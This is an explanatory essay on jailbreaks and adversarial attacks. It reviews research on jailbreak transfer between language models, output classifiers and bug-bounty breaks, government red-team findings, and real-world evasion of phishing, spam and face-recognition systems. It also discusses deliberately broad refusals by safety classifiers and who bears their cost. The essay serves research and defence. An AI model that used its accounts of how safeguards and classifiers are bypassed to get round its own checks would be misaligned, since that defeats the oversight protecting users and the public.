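A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model has even more freedom than a spammer with many advertisements, because they can word a request in countless ways and it doesn't matter if the wording looks strange. Jailbreaks are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but much of what makes image attacks work does not apply to text.

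### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by one step in 255, but can only replace a token with a different one. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so for text it is only a rough guide to which replacements might help. There are also too many combinations to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

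*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes automatic search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. According to the paper, the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, whereas for images, gradient methods find more serious failures than people do.

The perturbation budget, which keeps a picture's correct label the same, has no equivalent either. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever the request looked like, so the attacker can send any text x that satisfies

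H(f(x)) = 1,

where f(x) is the model's reply and H is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The hard part is defining H.

The attacker is also often the user. Unlike someone uploading a picture to a website, a person who asks a chatbot for forbidden instructions reads the reply, so they know at once whether they have succeeded. (An exception is an attacker who plants instructions in a document for somebody else's model to read.)

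Secret weights matter less for language models in one way, because people can reword a request by hand without gradients. They matter more in other ways, because automatic search still works best with gradients and someone who has the weights may not need a jailbreak at all. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into an open model, and its user can switch off any separate filter. The operator of a hosted model can prevent both.

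### Text that transfers

The best-known evidence that jailbreaks transfer comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the gradients of two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find text that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same text on commercial models. The table shows how often each model complied with 388 requests not used in the search.

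| Model | Request alone | Text made on Vicuna | Text made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

(The text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for the last column, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

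These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also depend on the counting method. PaLM-2 got eight chances to comply with each request, and the last column counts a success if any of the four texts worked. GPT-4 evidently resisted some requests whichever text came with them. Three of the four texts each worked on 24% to 35% of requests. If they had succeeded independently, at least one of those three would have worked on about 65% of requests, but at least one of all four worked on only 46.9%.

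Zou and colleagues also found that running the search for too long made the text less likely to transfer, perhaps because the text became overfitted to the surrogates.

### Text that doesn't

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models and got much weaker results. They measured the increase in harmful replies,

ΔASR = max(0, success rate with the added text − success rate without it),

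so that an attack got no credit for requests the model would have answered anyway. By this measure, GPT-4's 46.9% in the earlier study would be 38.9 points. They also had a separate model, Llama-Guard, judge the replies, because they considered the earlier method of looking for particular phrases unreliable.

Adversarial text optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco did not, on average, raise the rate of harmful replies from Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. Text optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa. White-box access to the target often didn't help much either. Text optimised directly on the 13-billion version raised that model's rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 points.

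Meade and colleagues found that how developers had taught the target to refuse mattered most. The resistant models had been trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models trained only to imitate good replies also refused plain harmful requests, but were much easier to jailbreak.

Meade and colleagues stress that their study doesn't show that transfer is impossible. Each test used three texts and 25 requests, or 75 attempts, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give these commercial results little weight because the companies might have patched the models or added filters without announcing it.

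### Pictures that jailbreak only the model they were made on

Many language models also accept pictures, which, unlike text, are continuous inputs with useful gradients. If gradients were all that an attacker lacked, picture jailbreaks should transfer well between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimising each picture to make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

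The pictures always worked on the models they were made on, usually within 500 gradient steps. They had almost no effect on other models, even ones that used the same image network or language model. Attacking eight models at once did not help, although using several surrogates had helped a great deal with image classifiers.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried easier cases, such as models that had started out identical and trained on overlapping data. A picture made on one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others' replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. They also tested later versions of a single model. After two more passes through the same training data, the score had fallen from 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack. When they attacked eight very similar models together, the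 picture usually worked almost as well on a ninth, but it failed completely when the ninth had gone through an extra training stage.

### What could reconcile these results

Similarity between the surrogate and the target explains much of the pattern. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate the kind of model that Zou and colleagues attacked. This may be why their adversarial text worked so well on GPT-3.5 and so poorly on Claude 2.

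But explaining transfer by similarity is circular if researchers call two models similar only because attacks transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and jailbreaks did not transfer between the two Llama 2 models, even though both come from the same developer and look alike on paper. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers a way to avoid this circularity by examining models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while reading text. Based on experiments with open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it attributes transfer to similarity in how models represent their inputs.

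The attacker's goal probably also affects whether an attack transfers. The captioning attacks of 2026 transferred well, but they only had to change what a model recognized in an image, and different image networks represent images in similar ways. A jailbreak image has to make the language model answer requests it would normally refuse, and developers train refusals in different ways.

Jailbreaks are therefore likely to transfer more easily to a model that was fine-tuned from a public model or trained on another model's replies. Hiding a model's weights protects it better if the model also differs from any that the attacker can download.

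### What services no longer show

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the highest of these along with the text, much as an image filter might report its scores. If a change of wording raises the chance that a reply starts with a particular word from 1% to 2%, a user who can see the probabilities can detect the change from one reply to each version. With only the text, the user would need thousands of replies to be confident of it.

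OpenAI and Google both restricted their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in 2024 that the probabilities returned with a model's replies could reveal a layer of its weights. Such restrictions make extraction and automatic search harder. They also affect honest customers, who use the probabilities to judge how sure a model is, rank possible answers or decide which replies a person should check. They do little against people who write jailbreaks by hand, who can see from the reply whether they have succeeded.

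An operator can go further and hide the fact that a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially didn't tell users when one set of safeguards acted, those meant to stop the model from helping to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic reversed the decision within days, and flagged requests now go visibly to a weaker model. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by outsiders, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. But users don't know why they are getting worse answers when the safeguard is hidden, and Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

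### Classifiers around the model

Operators now rely heavily on separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. The most detailed public tests are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads requests and another reads replies. The second estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. To train both, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics and had a language model generate examples of each. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

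Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This is strong evidence that easy attacks fail, but weaker evidence that a patient expert would fail, because participants averaged only about 12 hours each if everyone invited took part.

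The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. In automated tests, an improved system refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests than the model alone and needed 23.7% more computing. It stopped over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. A linear probe now monitors every exchange. It adds up the model's internal activations, each multiplied by a weight, much as a linear image filter adds up colour values. The computing it needs is negligible, because the model has already calculated the activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the request and reply together, and the system combines their scores:

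z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The table compares this design with three earlier ones. A serious break is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A full break does this for all eight. The last column shows how much computing each design adds.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Full breaks | Traffic refused | Added computing |
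|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 24% for the first design in the 2025 study.

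The newest design is certainly cheaper, but the evidence that it is also more robust is less firm. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious break. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, since one person may make thousands of them. The newest design could easily be no more robust than the one before it.

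The table also covers only the reward programme, so a zero in the full-breaks column means that no participant found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What official testers found

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for their developers, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours to get past those of a system released six months later.

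*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's testing team, reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. But the institute found that some hosted systems were about as quick to jailbreak as open ones, as were well-defended systems when the request was outside their best-protected topics. Davies gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Hosting a model lets an operator fix weaknesses after release and run classifiers that users can't remove, but keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the operator does neither.

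More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on their defences.

Testers have continued to jailbreak hosted models in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This weakens the claim by Rando and colleagues that people find better attacks than automatic search does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

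Fable 5 appears to have done better. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US and UK governments and other testers spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before release, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, and doubts that any company can make a model perfectly resistant today. It says it aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to catch successful ones quickly. To do this, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it says hurts its dealings with them.

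### Who pays for the refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, looks small next to the accuracy that robust image classifiers give up. To adapt the sceptics' comparison of harms to this rate, suppose that every refusal is a mistake, that one request in a million is a real attack, and that the language model's classifiers stop every attack. The classifiers are worth having if a successful attack does at least 500 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (0.0005 divided by 0.000001). For help with a biological weapon, the ratio would be far higher.

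But the average doesn't show who gets refused. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so a student or a doctor still got an answer, though not the best available. An August update cut the number of rerouted questions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

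Many of these refusals were deliberate. When Anthropic restored access to the model after the government's directive, it explained that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that an attack has to look very clearly safe to get through. It had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer wrongful refusals than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (Anthropic). Even so, at the end of November 2026 the company delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

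### Why robustness has become harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness was easier to study when researchers could state the problem in one sentence, such as keeping the label correct when no pixel changes by more than 8/255. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. For language models, they argue, researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful reply and no meaningful limit on what an attacker may send.

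Most studies now use another language model as the judge H. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and an attack that works on the target may also work on the judge. A defence can also get a perfect score by using the same judge as its filter, since it will block every reply the judge would have counted as a success. Human judges don't fully solve these problems, because non-experts can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

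In the dispute over Fable 5, both sides could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether its safeguards had failed, because that depends on the definition of failure. Days after the model launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic responded by suspending it for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

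Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks used for hacking on a scale from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the method works for, and how easy it is to use and discover. If the attacker gains nothing, the grade is 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that revealed a now-famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when nobody knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today.

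Rando and colleagues also report some opposing views. Stopping a model from ever giving certain information might be simpler than making it label every picture correctly, and a combination of imperfect defences might be safe enough in practice. But such a combination is hard to test from outside, because companies change their hosted models without notice and often block an attack soon after somebody reports it. This protects users, but other researchers may then be unable to repeat the test.

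## What attackers outside the laboratory do

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described above and published their methods. Criminals rarely publish theirs, so evidence of how they work has to come from detectors' logs, court cases and security companies' reports. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

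Such low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare. The search depended on people describing incidents in researchers' vocabulary, and operators can't report attacks they don't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore also examined the logs of a detector in commercial use.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. The detector examines each page with several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and one that looks for login forms. It combines their results into a score, blocks or allows the page if the score is clear, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. The phishers could not see the score. To learn whether the detector had caught a page, they would have had to subscribe to the vendor's product, open the page themselves and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

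The researchers concentrated on the 40 web domains that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded had given uncertain results for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from the detector's training data.

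On 25 of the 100 pages, the phisher had changed how the company's name looked in its logo. On 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 the phisher had cropped part of the image. Others stretched the logo, replaced it or left it out, and one misspelt "Password" as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades. None of them requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the pages had little in common with gradient-based adversarial examples.

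### Attacks that the sample would have missed

The sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Suppose the detector blocks pages that score above 0.7, allows those below 0.3 and refers the rest to analysts. A blurred logo that lowers a page's score from 0.95 to 0.5 would put the page in the sample, but a computed change that lowers the score to 0.05 would get the page through without an analyst seeing it. Attackers who optimise their changes can keep lowering the score past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues recommended, so their successes are especially likely to be missing from the sample.

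The researchers also judged the screenshots by eye, so they might have missed a faint perturbation and assumed that the detector found the page unfamiliar. The origin of an obvious change can also be unclear, because a blurred logo can look the same whether the phisher chose the blur by guesswork or computed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They have published the 100 screenshots, but these don't show how the phishers made the pages.

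The study is good evidence that phishers use crude changes, but much weaker evidence that they don't use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers have no reason to go beyond simple methods that work, but it is unclear how well these changes worked. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit, includes the phishing pages in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE reports that the altered logos fooled the classifier that compares a page with known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

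### A contest to evade phishing detectors

Simple methods can still take a lot of work. In a 2021 contest, contestants were given ten phishing pages and asked to rewrite the HTML, the code that determines what a browser displays. Each page had to look the same but get past seven detectors. Contestants could not see inside the detectors, but they could submit any page and read the probability of phishing that each detector gave it. A page evaded a detector if this probability was below 0.1.

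Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Testing each of the ten pages once on all seven detectors takes 70 queries, and the winners used fewer than five times that many. They used their detailed knowledge of HTML to work out promising changes before testing them. The fourth team probably had a program make and test changes, which takes many queries but little human effort.

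If we count every day up to each team's last submission, the two-person winning team took 84 person-days and the one-person third team took 12. The actual difference in effort may be smaller, because nobody recorded working hours and the winners said they had waited to see how others did. Some image services charge $1 per thousand queries, and at that price the 288 queries the winners saved would have cost 29 cents.

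The contest rewarded the winners for using few queries. They wrote that they had considered copying the detectors by querying them, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt part of this account, because the score the winners mention appeared only on day 41, ten days after the winners' first submission. But they think the winners might well have copied the detectors if there had been no public leaderboard, since copying takes more queries but possibly less work.

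A criminal has little reason to save queries unless the service charges a lot for them, limits them or monitors them for suspicious activity. Researchers who compare attacks only by query count can therefore mistake the more laborious attack for the easier one. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the detectors returned exact probabilities and no contestant lost an account for submitting a phishing page.

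In a similar contest in 2020, contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past several malware detectors without breaking the programs. The best detector that other contestants had entered included a layer meant to catch attackers who probe it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware. The winning attackers still got all their programs past every detector by embedding each one inside another program.

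### Security products that researchers fooled

Attacks on commercial products reveal more about real defences, but researchers carried out many of the best-known ones. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security attacked a Proofpoint email filter. They could not inspect its model, but the filter wrote its scores into email headers. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which republishes MITRE's record of the case, the researchers collected scored emails and trained a neural network to predict one of the scores from the words in a message.

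They then searched this copy for words that raised or lowered the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" made a message look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look worse. They used these results to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter. In this transfer attack on a hidden model, they optimised the choice of words instead of making faint changes to pixels. The researchers did not use the attack to harm anyone.

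Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack achieved. The company says that the copied score was an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also used a second spam engine that updated itself in real time. It rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. Proofpoint had an interest in minimizing the problem, but a good score from one component doesn't show that an email would have reached an inbox.

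The company also explained that if a customer's mail server bounced a message sent to a non-existent address, the headers could carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could prevent this by checking addresses first or by removing the scores from the headers. Outsiders could read enough of the filter's output to train a copy, even though the weights had stayed secret.

Anyone could buy Cylance's antivirus software and take it apart, because it was not a hosted model. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber did so and found a list that the software used to avoid flagging harmless programs. They copied text associated with the list into malicious files, which the software then passed as safe. The researchers needed no gradients, and they reported the weakness to the company. Raff and colleagues think a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies, since the company could not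 stop customers from inspecting the product.

ATLAS also records gradient attacks on hosted models. In another exercise, Microsoft's internal red team attacked one of the company's own Azure services in 2020. The operation included using a valid account and extracting data. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the team made adversarial examples offline using the target's own model and data, checked them through the service's interface, and then used them to fool the production system. Hosting the model did not help once the attackers had a copy of it.

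Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's malware detectors without white-box access. In such systems, software on the customer's computer extracts features from a file and sends them to the company's servers, where the model runs. Knowing which features the model used was enough for the researchers to get most of their altered malware past it.

### Fraud against face recognition

Criminals have stolen large sums by getting past face recognition. In China, two people set up a shell company and used false identities to send invoices through a government tax system in Shanghai, starting in 2018. They collected $77 million. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes how they did it:

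1. They bought personal details and high-resolution photographs of other people's faces on the black market.
2. They registered accounts in those people's names.
3. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces moved and blinked.
4. They used modified phones to feed the videos to the face-recognition service as if they came from the camera.

The attackers could submit videos and see whether the service accepted them. The record contains no mention of access to the model's weights or of an optimised perturbation. MITRE calls the fraud an "adversarial attack" in a fact sheet, but the system may have identified the face correctly. It wrongly accepted a doctored video as a live person. A model trained to resist small changes in pixels could have made the same mistake.

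An American fraudster used even simpler methods against ID.me, a company that checks identities online. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. ID.me's software correctly matched the selfie to the licence, because both showed the same man. Between October 2020 and December 2021 he filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and received at least $3.4 million. He could not inspect ID.me's model either, and he did not need an optimised adversarial example to get past it.

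These frauds show that hiding the weights does little to protect a system that can't tell a forged document or video from a real one, but they are poor evidence that criminals use small perturbations.

### Raff and colleagues' objections

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. They took most of them from ATLAS, leaving out cases that had no other detailed account or relied only on human effort, and added some well-known studies. They raised six kinds of objection to the cases.

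| Objection | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal | A hat with a printed pattern that confuses face recognition |
| The attack would not give a real attacker what they want | The hat; a copied translation service; Proofpoint; a sound that fools voice identification |
| Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely have stopped it | The tax fraud; voice identification |
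| The attack took place in an academic setting that ignored the rest of the system | The hat; translation; voice identification |
| Academics attacked a realistic or real system, but it is unclear who would do so with malice | Translation |
| Somebody reported the weakness and the company responded, but perhaps no attacker ever used it | Cylance; Proofpoint; leaked data from a face-recognition company |

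The eighth case, in which Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, drew no objection, but neither side needed machine learning.

Some of these objections are strong. A large printed pattern on a hat attracts any guard's attention, and the Proofpoint researchers attacked only part of the company's defences. But the objection to the tax fraud is about the remedy, and the thieves still got $77 million from a system that relied on face recognition. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or in-person registration with a cryptographic key, either of which might have prevented the theft.

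An attacker who wants to cause mistranslations needs to copy a translation service for only one language pair. Raff and colleagues object to the translation attack on the grounds that nobody would bother to copy a service with over 100 languages one pair at a time, but this may be true only of a competitor who wants to steal the product.

Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, which real attackers seem to prefer. Their review is therefore better evidence about automated attacks than about whether people can fool deployed models. In the cases they did examine, they found robust models most useful where attackers might gain white-box access, so they treat hosting a model as real protection as long as nobody breaks in.

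### The record in 2025 and 2026

MITRE now rates the evidence for each attack method. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a method is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE rates manual changes to an input as realized, but white-box optimisation, query attacks and transfer attacks only as demonstrated.

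This is the most direct evidence that attackers outside the laboratory still rely on simple methods. It is four years newer than the phishing study but has some of the same weaknesses. MITRE can rate only incidents that somebody noticed, understood and made public, and a successful transfer attack may leave no trace except one ordinary-looking picture.

ATLAS grew from 33 case studies in October 2025 to 57 by August 2026, according to EC-Council, a company that trains security professionals. MITRE labels only 11 of the first 37 in its numbering as incidents and the other 26 as exercises, though EC-Council calls all 57 "real-world". Only four of the 11 incidents involve somebody trying to get a forged or altered input past a model meant to stop it: the phishing pages, the tax fraud, the ID.me fraud and a tool for opening accounts under false identities. Others concern stolen passwords, malware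 hidden in downloadable models and users who taught a Microsoft chatbot to post abuse. One records a researcher's discovery of a security hole at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, not an attack by criminals.

The growth also partly reflects how MITRE collects cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 20 case studies, made it easier for outsiders to submit them and extended the coverage of language models and AI agents. The rise from 33 to 57 is therefore weak evidence that attacks have become more common.

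MITRE rates direct prompt injection against language models as realized, meaning that a real attacker has typed instructions into a model to make it behave in ways its operator did not intend. Hand-written text can be enough for such an attack. Criminals have also bypassed hosted models' defences by stealing customers' login details. In 2024, the security company Sysdig found attackers using stolen credentials to reach language models on several cloud services, with a system for passing the access on to other criminals. Sysdig estimated that unauthorised use of a single model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. The attackers did not need the weights, and an adversarial example would not have given them this access.

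### What practitioners and researchers look for

Surveys from 2020 to 2022 found little concern about adversarial examples among people who build and run machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about such attacks and were more worried about tampering with training data. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Another team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, and the general response was "Why do so?"

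This could mean that practitioners see few attacks or that they don't look for them. In one 2022 interview study, a third of developers felt insecure about adversarial attacks, and the interviewers concluded that most did not understand machine-learning security well enough to protect their systems. The surveys are better evidence of companies' priorities than of what attackers do. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models. The few results in the incident database in August 2022 don't support that prediction.

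Researchers mostly studied systems other than those criminals are known to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their tests and only 5% used malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

### Whether AI has made attacks cheaper

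If attackers avoid complicated methods because those methods take too much skill and time, they might start using them once AI systems can do the work. There is direct evidence of such a change in identity fraud. The people behind the Chinese tax fraud had to combine stolen photographs, animation software, a virtual camera and modified phones. By October 2024, the security company Cato Networks had found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that generates forged identity documents and matching selfie videos. Buyers could use it to try to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges without knowing how to make either.

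ProKYC makes convincing forgeries, but that doesn't show that AI has made it easier for criminals to compute adversarial examples or write the code for them. Researchers have automated parts of this work, as in the scene edits by Song and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute's search for universal jailbreaks. Both results suggest that attacks can now take less human effort than in the 2021 contest, at least for people who already have the tools. Neither result shows that criminals have adopted similar tools.
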